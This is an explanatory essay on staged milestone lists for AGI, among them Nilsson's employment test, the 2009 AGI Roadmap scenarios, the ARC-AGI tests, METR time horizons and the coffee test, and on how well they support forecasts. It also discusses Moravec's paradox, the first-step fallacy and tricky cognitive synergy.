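# Staged lists of tasks on the way to AGI, and whether they help forecast progress

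## What a staged list of AGI tasks is, and what a forecast needs from it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of cognitive work that people can. Since at least 2009, researchers, companies and forecasters have divided the path to AGI into steps, partly to judge how far the field has come. A staged list is a set of tasks, levels or goals that its makers present as successive steps towards AGI. Each step is a milestone, and people should be able to recognise when an AI system reaches it. The pass condition is the evidence that counts as reaching a milestone, and the gap is the time between reaching one milestone and the next. If the milestone is "AI can translate a novel", for instance, the pass condition might be that a panel of editors prefers the AI's translation to a published human one at least half the time.

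*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any operation that needs it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, independently coined the term in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. The book's definition put more weight on self-understanding and on learning to solve problems that the system did not know about when it was built. People still use the term in both senses, so a list of steps toward one may not suit the other.

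The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems, which engineers build for one task or a small family of tasks. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) gives two examples from IBM. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov, but applying it to another problem would have required substantial reprogramming. Watson beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy in 2011, and moving it to insurance or call-centre work would also have required reprogramming, along with people to score the relevant data. People use general-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude, for many tasks without rebuilding them for each one. A narrow system may reach a milestone with methods that are useless for every other step on the list, while a general-purpose model that reaches one milestone may also have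 reached several others.

### The usual endpoint: Nilsson's employment test

Most staged lists need a last step, and the most common choice comes from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research. In a 2005 article, he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which AI programs pass when they can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. A machine passes the Turing test if human judges cannot tell its conversation from a person's. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) describes the two tests as differing in purpose, since Nilsson cared whether a machine could do useful work, not whether it could fool anyone.

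Nilsson meant the test to measure progress, as the fraction of jobs that machines could do acceptably, as well as to give a pass or fail. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reproduces his sample of job titles from an American employment database, which includes computer programmer, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard, and his reply was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" In the passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argues for building general-purpose, "educable" systems that could learn any of thousands of jobs, rather than automating the jobs one at a time. However, a set of narrow systems, one for each job, would also get a full score.

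The test also doesn't define "acceptably", and because it measures a plain fraction of job titles, geographers count as much as retail salespeople. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that the test counts only paid, visible employment and ignores the unpaid digital labour that goes into AI. The list also includes a lot of physical work, so a system could do every desk job and still fail.

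Later definitions mostly refine Nilsson's idea. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work". The 2019 survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) asked about machines that collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier survey of AI researchers, required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

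Such differences in wording have large effects on forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in the same series. The combined forecast was an even chance that machines could outperform people at every task by 2047, and at every occupation by 2116. The 2017 paper had described the two questions as logically similar, and both are about what machines could do, whether or not employers would use them. Wording therefore seems to account for much of the 69-year difference.

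Forecasters can also disagree because they have different events in mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is widely deployed and when it has measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. A milestone's date means little unless the forecaster specifies which of these events it refers to.

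### What people use the steps for, and what forms they take

Adams and colleagues wanted to coordinate research because they thought the greatest nontechnical obstacle to AGI was that research groups had no common framework for working together and comparing results. Other lists are meant to show progress. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) offers a common language for comparing models and assessing their risks. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute adds in its summary of the paper that shared definitions would help policymakers write clear criteria.

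Staged lists can also guide policy, because a government can decide in advance what it will do when AI reaches a milestone. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners revisit any scenario with a long timeline once AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or once AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues against using AGI as such a trigger, because AI does not gain all its abilities at the same time. There is therefore no clear finish line, and a system could threaten national security yet not count as AGI because it cannot fold clothes. The paper proposes basing policy on three specific capabilities instead: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research.

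The remaining use, predicting dates, requires the most from a list. Research groups can coordinate around a list even if its order proves wrong, and a policy trigger can work if officials can recognise the event and still have time to act. But a forecaster has to use the steps already reached to estimate how long the rest will take.

Staged lists come in three forms. The first and simplest is a list of tasks, such as the 32 milestones that researchers dated in the 2017 paper, where any order comes from the respondents' answers. The second is a ladder of levels, whose order is fixed in advance. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises a ladder by Morris and colleagues in which a "Competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" one at the 90th and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th. The third is a developer's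 public goal of having a certain kind of system by a certain date. Such a goal is partly a forecast and partly a plan, since the developer can put money and staff behind it. The developer may also be the one who judges whether the goal was met.

### Where the steps come from

Whoever draws up a list needs some ground for choosing these steps over others. The lists in use rest on five:

- Stages of child development: Adams and colleagues arranged test tasks between birth and adulthood, with the help of the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, so that a task for an infant's abilities precedes one that needs a schoolchild's logic.
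- Theories of human cognition: Burnell and colleagues name ten faculties, among them perception, memory and metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), and propose to score AI systems on each against a sample of adults.
- Paid jobs: Nilsson's fraction rises each time machines become able to do another occupation.
- What current systems fail at: a list-maker who sees that chatbots forget last month's instructions adds a step for remembering them.
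- A causal account of which ability speeds up the next: in Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, better AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI.

Some of these grounds support more inference than others. Child development has an order, but it is the order for children, and Burnell and colleagues think it likely that some aspects of human cognition will not matter for artificial systems. Their ten faculties have no built-in order, since a system may be strong in reasoning and weak in memory, or the reverse. Job titles have no order either, except where one job contains another task. A list of current failures stays close to the evidence, but today's weaknesses may be a poor guide to what will limit systems after those weaknesses are gone.

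Only the causal account explains why the gaps between steps would have a particular length. If AI does more of the research, the next step should come sooner, unless something else runs short. Davidson thinks the extra labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of computing power, but that such a shortage could still slow progress later. So even on this account, the length of the next gap depends on a quantity that nobody has yet measured.

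### Three requirements

A forecaster needs a clear pass condition for each milestone, or there will be no agreed date for when it was reached. Adams and colleagues warn that a loosely specified test can produce a convincing demonstration that other researchers cannot repeat or compare with their own work. Published frameworks often don't make their pass conditions clear enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores ways of judging claims about AGI, gives the levels of Morris and colleagues only partial credit for testability, because they describe what future benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) should be like but do not supply one.

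The list also needs a stable order, meaning that AI systems complete the earlier steps first. This is guaranteed when a later step includes an earlier one. For example, Foresight Institute points out that a housekeeping cleaner's job includes making coffee in a stranger's home, which others had proposed as a separate test, so a machine that can do the whole job can make the coffee. Otherwise, only the record of when AI systems completed each step can show whether the order holds.

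Finally, reaching a milestone has to be evidence of how much time is left. A list can fail to provide this evidence even if its pass conditions and order are perfect. Suppose a list for an AI editor has three steps. In the first, the system corrects the spelling in a fixed set of manuscripts. In the second, it corrects the spelling and grammar. In the third, it does all the work of a publisher's editor for a year, including correcting spelling and grammar, to the authors' satisfaction. Independent judges can mark each step, and no system can reach the steps out of order because each includes the one before.

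Suppose that a system takes the first step in year 1 and the second in year 3. A forecaster had thought two futures equally likely. In one, the methods that fixed the grammar also handle the rest of the job, and the third step falls in year 5. In the other, the job needs a kind of judgement that nobody knows how to build, and the third step falls in year 30. Both futures predicted the first two steps for years 1 and 3. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities, gives

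odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the end is near ÷ probability of the evidence if the end is far).

Here the two probabilities are equal, so their ratio is 1, and the forecaster still has even odds between year 5 and year 30 after the system completes another step. If the forecaster had a reason to think a two-year gap was three times as probable in the first future as in the second, the odds would move to three to one, or a 75% chance of the early date. That reason can't come from the order of the steps alone; it has to come from some connection between the early gaps and the late ones, such as a shared method or bottleneck.

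### Time horizons

*Modeling Progress in AI* (2015) argues that forecasters need measures of degree, because a test that a system simply passes or fails shows no trend until the day it passes. The best-known measure of this kind today is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a given success rate. The evaluation organisation METR, whose initials stand for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, publishes time horizons for leading models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long human experts take over each task, mostly by paying professionals to attempt it. They then run the AI on the tasks and fit a curve to its successes and failures. In simplified form, the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

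p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the length at which the model succeeds half the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. This measures how long the tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. GPT-5's chance of success also varied among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work, so even a model with an eight-hour horizon would be far from passing Nilsson's test.

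Even when a time horizon doubles at a steady rate, the doublings can represent different increases in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AI systems, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Long horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure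 as they grew.

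## The 2009 AGI Roadmap: tasks placed by stages of child development

Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised the AGI Roadmap Workshop at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. Adams and eleven colleagues, including Goertzel and Arel, published the resulting roadmap in *AI Magazine* in 2012. Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account from the days after the workshop, describes the aim as finding milestones and metrics for judging progress. According to the participant, the main difficulty was that nobody knew how intelligence works, or even whether it rests on a few powerful principles or a huge jumble of techniques.

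A technology roadmap usually shows one route from a known starting point to a goal. The workshop had no agreed starting point, because research groups were building very different systems, and at first it had no agreed goal. The group therefore drew a landscape that runs from birth to adulthood, with Nilsson's employment test as its end point, and placed test tasks on it without drawing a route between them.

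### How the authors built the map

Adams and colleagues began with a list of what a general AI system needs, from Laird and Wray's *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010). They adapted it into eight characteristics of tests and agents and twelve requirements for the system's design. For instance, the test environment has to be complex and open to change, and other agents have to affect how well the system does. The system has to hold beliefs about things it can't currently perceive, know something about its own thinking and learn as it goes. Laird and Wray had also required a fixed structure for all tasks, but the roadmap lets the system change its structure dramatically, as long as it does so without a programmer's help.

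These requirements screen out most narrow systems, but Laird and Wray thought them necessary and not yet sufficient. In a passage the roadmap quotes, they also warned that a design that meets some of the requirements may not extend to the rest. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because a system could meet ten of the twelve with a design that can't be extended to meet the other two.

The second step was to give the landscape two axes, each from a theory of child development. One axis has Piaget's four stages:

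- Sensorimotor (birth to 2 years): infants learn to perceive and move, which includes grasping, walking and searching for hidden objects.
- Preoperational (2 to 6 years): children form memories and mental images, draw and speak, but don't yet connect their ideas with consistent logic.
- Concrete operational (6 years to adolescence): children reason about classes of things and about numbers.
- Formal operational (from adolescence): young people use deduction and reason about hypothetical events.

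The other axis comes from the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who emphasised what children get from other people. Its three divisions are internalisation, in which a child who first thinks aloud learns to think silently; the zone of proximal development, which covers what a child can do with help but not alone; and tools of intellectual adaptation, which are the books, calculators and traditions that a culture hands on. Unlike Piaget's stages, these divisions have no ages attached, so nobody can check a task's position on this axis against the age at which children manage it.

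The roadmap then listed 14 competency areas, from perception, memory and attention to emotion, building things and working with quantities. It called the list intuitive because cognitive science could not supply a complete one. The list was meant to stop researchers from testing only the abilities that were easy to test in their environments.

Finally, they placed scenarios on the landscape. A scenario combines a set of tasks with an environment and with assumptions about how the system interacts with it. The paper announces seven, but it describes only six, and the same six appear on the finished map:

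- General video-game learning: a system learns a wide range of video games, including some that its developers have never seen, from the same picture, sound and controls that a human player gets. The game's score acts as its pleasure or pain.
- Preschool: a robot or a virtual character plays with blocks and balls, joins group conversations and takes versions of the tests that psychologists give to young children.
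- Reading comprehension: a system works through the grade-school reading curriculum, from picture books to judging whether an author is being fair, and takes the children's own assessments.
- Story or scene comprehension: a system watches a film or cartoon and retells it in words, or turns a written story into a film sequence.
- School learning: a virtual student joins a real high-school class, studies from its textbook and has to get on with the other students.
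- The Wozniak test: a robot makes coffee in a house that it has never entered.

The paper doesn't identify a seventh. Counting the employment test would bring the total to seven, but the authors treat it as the goal of the whole map. The coffee test comes closest to having a full pass condition. For most of the others, the authors left the exact tasks and scores to later work.

### Why the competencies have no order

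The 2009 AGI Roadmap deliberately leaves its competencies unordered, although its map looks like a timetable. Research groups were pursuing the same abilities in very different sequences. Those working on deep learning or on robots that develop like children often started with perception and movement and planned to add language and inference later, while groups that built their systems on formal logic tended to start with language and inference. Any official order would have favoured one camp, and the roadmap was meant to encourage the camps to collaborate.

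They also let researchers skip the parts that nobody could yet build. In the school scenario, hidden staff are allowed to recognise speech and analyse the scene for the system, so a research group can study how the system learns without waiting for better perception. Under these rules, a system could do well on the high school tasks before any robot could manage the preschool tasks.

A developer could pass a long list of tasks with a system that has no general ability, by writing a narrow program for each task and adding code that recognises the task and runs the matching program. The 2009 AGI Roadmap calls this shortcut the "big switch statement", after the programming statement that checks an input to choose which code to run. To counter this, the Roadmap recommends broad families of tasks in settings that nobody has fixed in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool or textbook. It adds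 that many of the competencies involve learning, so even the narrow programs would have to learn a good deal.

The roadmap's only rule for measuring progress is based on the share of competency areas a system covers. If the system does well on tasks from 25% of the areas, its creators can claim interesting progress. At 50%, across several scenarios, they can claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they can say they are almost there. With 14 areas, these thresholds are about 4, 7 and 13 areas.

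The authors describe this as a qualitative guide, but it is a weak one. A system could do well in 13 areas and lack only "actuation", which covers physical skills, tool use and navigation. How close its developers were to AGI would then depend entirely on how long actuation took to develop. Goertzel himself later argued, with Jared Wigmore, that partial progress is hard to measure because the value of abilities may become apparent only when they are combined.

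### Video games and the ARC-AGI tests

The nearest current equivalent to the video-game scenario is ARC-AGI-3, the third in a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. The first version consists of puzzles on coloured grids. A test-taker sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects hold together as they move, and no language or schooling.

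AI systems struggled for years with such puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that the winner of the first public contest, in 2020, solved about 20%. Systems that relied on matching patterns from their training data failed because each puzzle gives only a few examples. Scores rose sharply once systems could adapt to a puzzle while working on it, either by training further on its examples or by reasoning at length before answering.

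ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the grids but uses rules with several steps, and people need about five minutes for each puzzle. Chollet and colleagues (May 2025) reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 model scored 3%. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize result that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted that month in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four small teams passed 85% in this year's contest with programs that run offline. The previous year's winner scored 24%.

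Some of this rise may come from training on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. The foundation concluded that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training. It also suspects that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on enough such puzzles to reduce the need for fresh reasoning.

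ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by experiment. Each game has at least six levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers checked the games against existing video games and against each other, so that a player could not succeed by remembering a similar one. The score depends on how many actions the system needs compared with people who are also new to the game. This is close to the 2009 idea of having a system learn unknown games by trial and observation, and recording how long it takes.

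When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored below 1%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one.

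In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one it also keeps its earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the effect of these settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. It solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

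Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the test setup for the high score. However, neither setting includes information about the games, and people playing a game also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. The adapted score is therefore the fairer measure of whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as people do. The standard score is more useful for comparing different companies' models.

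Other developers have also made progress with much smaller systems. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reached 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available model running on a single graphics card. The system learned each game only by recording confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code in its files.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of the 2009 scenario. Its designers made the games turn-based to test reasoning, not perception or reflexes. In the roadmap's scenario, the system would play from live video and sound, and the games would range from Pong to three-dimensional ones such as Tomb Raider and Half-Life. AI has shown that it can learn an unfamiliar game on a simplified screen, but the fast, visual part of the scenario needs separate evidence. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the AI researcher and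 critic Marcus (2026) called the September result impressive but no proof of AGI, and thought the key question was how robust the ability would be elsewhere.

The first ARC-AGI test lasted about five years and the third about six months, which is strong evidence of faster progress in this kind of reasoning. But the foundation designs each version around what current systems can't do, so the shrinking intervals don't show how many more versions it will need.

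### Preschool, reading and school

These scenarios are harder to date because the roadmap set no scores for them, but some of its sample tasks are easy to compare with current results. In one preschool task, Sam watches Ben put a red ball in a red box, then leaves the room. Ben moves the ball to a blue box, and the system has to say where Sam thinks it is. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) found that GPT-4 and human participants both answered questions of this type almost perfectly. The test is famous, so GPT-4's training data may have included many copies of it.

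The academic half of the school scenario now looks easy. The virtual student must progress steadily through a textbook, from simple problems to advanced ones, and by July 2026 OpenAI could say that GPT-5.6 Sol had settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem about networks. But the student is also judged on how it approaches problems, how it gets on with classmates and whether its presence affects their learning, and a mathematical proof is not evidence of any of these. Models that take in both text and images should easily be able to pass grade-school reading tests and retell a picture story, though this is an inference from their other abilities.

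The roadmap offers two versions of preschool, one for a virtual character and one for a robot, and the difference between them is large. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) gave five of Anthropic's Claude models six everyday situations, first as written descriptions and then as scenes in which the model controlled a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but did much worse in the simulation, where they had to work out for themselves what was around them and often failed. Haiku 5.5, for example, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulated runs. The researchers designed the scenes to expose failures, so the rates don't carry over to real homes.

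### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, said in an interview that he doubted a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. The workshop participant who wrote the Foresight account turned this into a test and proposed it there. The robot must knock or ring at the door of an ordinary home, explain itself and wait to be invited in. It must then find the kitchen and the coffee supplies, make the coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help, and the householder must have no connection with the developers and no special knowledge of robots.

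Adams and colleagues note that the robot might knock at the wrong door or bump into a pet. If part of the coffee pot is missing, the robot has to know that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't. They estimate that most 10-year-olds could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice in various kitchens.

The test's proposer argued that the only economical way to pass is to build a robot that can learn any similar chore. A developer could program most of the skills by hand, but building a coffee machine into the robot would be much cheaper.

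Several robots can now make coffee. Electronics360's *AI robot tackles coffee-making while also tackling real-world challenges* (2025) describes one at Edinburgh University that adjusts to obstacles as it works. TechSpot watched Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, prepare an espresso in a Californian kitchen. These demonstrations cover only one part of the test, handling cups and machines. Demonstrations can also mislead. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, told TechCentral.ie that most humanoid robots on show either have a human operator or follow very specific routines.

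Nobody appears to have run the complete coffee test, and the nearest published trial involves other chores. In September 2026 the robotics company Figure rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area that its robots had never entered, and its chief executive, Adcock (2026), released four hours of footage. The robots had to put scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them away, and make a bed. Bernard (2026) reports in *Ce robot a fait le ménage dans des dizaines de maison* that they succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%.

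The marking was strict. According to the Chinese outlet Tencent Technology (腾讯科技, in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*), a robot had to collect all 13 to 15 toys to pass the first chore, half-finished work earned no credit, and a single safety intervention by a person counted as failure. But Figure ran the trial itself and had already trained the robots on these three chores in other places, so the trial tested whether they could repeat known chores with unfamiliar furniture, towels and toys. The coffee test also requires a robot to hold a conversation, search for supplies and use a machine it may never have seen.

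A 56% success rate is a bigger problem in long tasks. If a robot had that chance on each of three chores, and success on one did not affect the others, it would complete all three in about 18% of homes (0.56 × 0.56 × 0.56). The coffee test also requires every step to succeed, since a robot that fails at the door or the cupboard cannot go on to pour the coffee.

### Moravec's paradox

The paper's descriptions suggest an approximate age for most of the scenarios, so readers can compare the order for children with the order for AI.

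| Scenario | Age of the child | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preschool, virtual | Preschool | Sample reasoning tasks solved in text; no overall score exists |
| Preschool, robot | Preschool | Partial: 56% on three household chores in unfamiliar homes |
| Reading comprehension | Grade school | Probably within reach |
| Wozniak coffee test | About 10 | Coffee-making demonstrated; full test apparently not attempted |
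| School learning | High school | Academic part far exceeded; social part unmeasured |
| Story or scene comprehension | Wide range | Retelling probably within reach; no overall score exists |
| General video-game learning | Wide range | Solved for turn-based games on a simple screen |

AI was solving research problems in mathematics while robots still failed at nearly half their attempts to tidy toys, fold towels or make a bed. In December 2026, DeGeurin still called folding a single towel one of the trickiest tasks for robots (*Robots are finally folding towels*). Anyone using the map as a timetable would have expected a robot to tidy a nursery first, make coffee some years later and reach high-school mathematics last.

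The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Others named this Moravec's paradox. He attributed it to evolution, which has refined sight and movement over hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent. The older skills feel effortless because they rely on a lot of unconscious processing, so people underestimate how hard they are to build.

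The broad order fits Moravec's account well, as do the results of Bhamidipaty and colleagues. Their robot existed only in simulation, so its failures can't have come from weak motors or clumsy hands. The failures suggest that making sense of a scene is difficult in itself.

The evolutionary age of an ability can't fully explain how long the ARC-AGI tests lasted. The first version contains nothing physical, yet it went unbeaten for five years, even by systems that could already write fluent essays. A defender of Moravec could say this is because the puzzles depend on infants' core knowledge of objects and space, which is also ancient. But ARC-AGI-3 depends on the same knowledge and was beaten in only six months.

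The supply of training data explains some of what evolution does not. The ARC Prize Foundation argues that current reasoning models can automate any field if the underlying model knows enough about it and the field provides exact feedback on whether an answer is correct. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. Housework met neither for a long time, because the internet has plenty of text but few detailed records of how people move their hands to fold a towel.

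Figure's trial tested this directly by comparing two versions of its robot model. Both had the same design, the same training on the three chores and the same test, but only one had first learned from Index, a large collection of recordings of human behaviour. That version succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 9% for the other. At least for these chores, much of the difficulty came from a lack of data.

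The two explanations are compatible, since evolution may have given infants what a robot has to get from recordings, but they lead to different forecasts. If the depth of physical skill is the main obstacle, progress should stay slow. If the main obstacle is a shortage of data, companies can reduce it by spending money. 腾讯科技 reports that Index grows by about 35 minutes of human experience every second and that Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power for training.

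Forecasters have been both too optimistic and too cautious about household robots. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who said in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away, and a South Korean minister who said in 2005 that every household in the country would have a robot by 2020. The roboticist Benjie Holson, by contrast, was too cautious. In September 2025 he published a graded list of chores for humanoid robots, from tasks such as opening a door with a round knob to ones such as buttoning and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* reports that robots beat his test within months.

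Moravec's paradox would have helped a forecaster in 2009 guess that physical tasks would come late, but not how late. Estimating the delay requires knowing whether progress in reasoning speeds up progress in robotics. There is some early evidence that it does. Bhamidipaty and colleagues point to two 2026 studies in which Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model not built for robots, handled objects better than the best models designed for that purpose.

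## The argument that early steps say little about later ones

Moravec's paradox concerns the order of milestones. A more basic objection, which critics have made since the 1960s, is that even a list in the right order would reveal little about how far away AGI is. Some critics expect the later steps to be far harder than the early ones, while others think nobody can predict when the later steps will come. These are separate claims, because people can sometimes predict accurately when a very hard step will come, and an unpredictable step may come soon.

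### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who worked on machine translation in its early years, recalled that researchers solved so many problems in the first year that many of them thought a working system was close. But they had solved the simplest problems, and the "few" that remained were very hard. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) quoted this account and found the same pattern of early success followed by sudden difficulty throughout AI.

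Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Three years later, a ten-year-old novice beat the chess program Simon had helped to write. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems from school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but this did not happen.

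Bar-Hillel called the mistake the "first-step fallacy". *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's later definition, which describes it as the belief that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their first programs, so that even a trivial advance counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was on its way to the moon.

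The argument has two premises. The first is that researchers solve the easiest problems first, so those who have solved 90 of a project's 100 problems may have done much less than 90% of the work. The second is that abilities don't lie on a single scale, so some early successes aren't steps toward AGI. Dreyfus thought that digital computers could manage rote association and simple formal systems such as logic, would make only limited progress on chess, and could not handle everyday language.

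He was right about Simon's date but wrong that digital computers were near their limits. No computer beat a reigning world chess champion in a match until 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. But even Mitchell, who defends the first-step argument, lists chess, Go and translation between hundreds of languages among the tasks that proved relatively easy for machines. Machines can now largely solve the problem Bar-Hillel gave as an example of a very hard one.

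A defender of Dreyfus can point out that machine translation came to work well only after researchers replaced dictionaries and hand-written rules with neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data. Someone who counted the improvements to mechanical dictionaries in 1955 would have learned nothing about when neural networks would start to work. The first-step argument is therefore strongest when a later milestone needs a new method.

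The argument is weaker when one method keeps working. One of Mitchell's examples of the fallacy was the description of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, as a "step toward general intelligence". GPT-3 worked by predicting the next word of a text. In 2025, an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, called that model a next-word prediction machine too. It had a lot of further training that GPT-3 lacked, but GPT-3 was still an early step on the way to a distant one.

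### Tricky cognitive synergy

Goertzel, a co-organiser of the 2009 roadmap workshop, later proposed a different reason why partial progress is hard to see. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) start from the "cognitive synergy" hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components working together. They imagine an AGI that needs ten components. It performs at human level with all ten, is badly impaired with eight, and can hardly do anything with six or seven.

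Suppose developers add one component a year. After six years they have built 60% of the system, but a forecaster who looks only at its performance sees almost no progress. Most of the visible progress comes in the last three years. The numbers are only an illustration, and Goertzel and Wigmore expect other designs to need a different number of components.

Synergy alone would make progress look slow and then sudden, but it wouldn't make intermediate tests useless. A system with eight components should still beat one with seven on some test. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore add a stronger premise, and call the combination "tricky cognitive synergy". They suppose that for any task, somebody could build a system that is much simpler than any six of the ten components combined and does the task better than those six together. Their reason is that a component that must cooperate with many others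 has to be more flexible, and so takes more work to build. They say this matches their experience with OpenCog, their own AGI project.

If the premise is true, test scores aren't evidence that AGI is either near or far away. A high score on a story-comprehension test probably comes from a simple program designed for such tests, and even a six-component AGI would get a low score.

Goertzel and Wigmore say they have not proved any of this. The argument is convenient for people building an unfinished AGI, because it implies that they needn't worry much about impressive intermediate results, though Goertzel and Wigmore deny that this was their motive. In the discussion that followed, Russell Wallace suggested a compound test of many different tasks. Goertzel replied that the ranking of systems would then depend on how the tasks were weighted. But a compound test still challenges his premise,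 because even if a simple program exists for each task, a collection of thousands of such programs is not simple.

The premise also makes a prediction that anyone can check: narrow systems should keep beating unfinished general ones on intermediate tasks.

### Narrow and general systems on the same problems

For a long time, early steps were a poor guide to later ones. Willison quotes a comment in which OpenAI's Noam Brown recalled that researchers working on games such as Go, poker and Diplomacy would spend years on an AI that mastered one game and could do little else.

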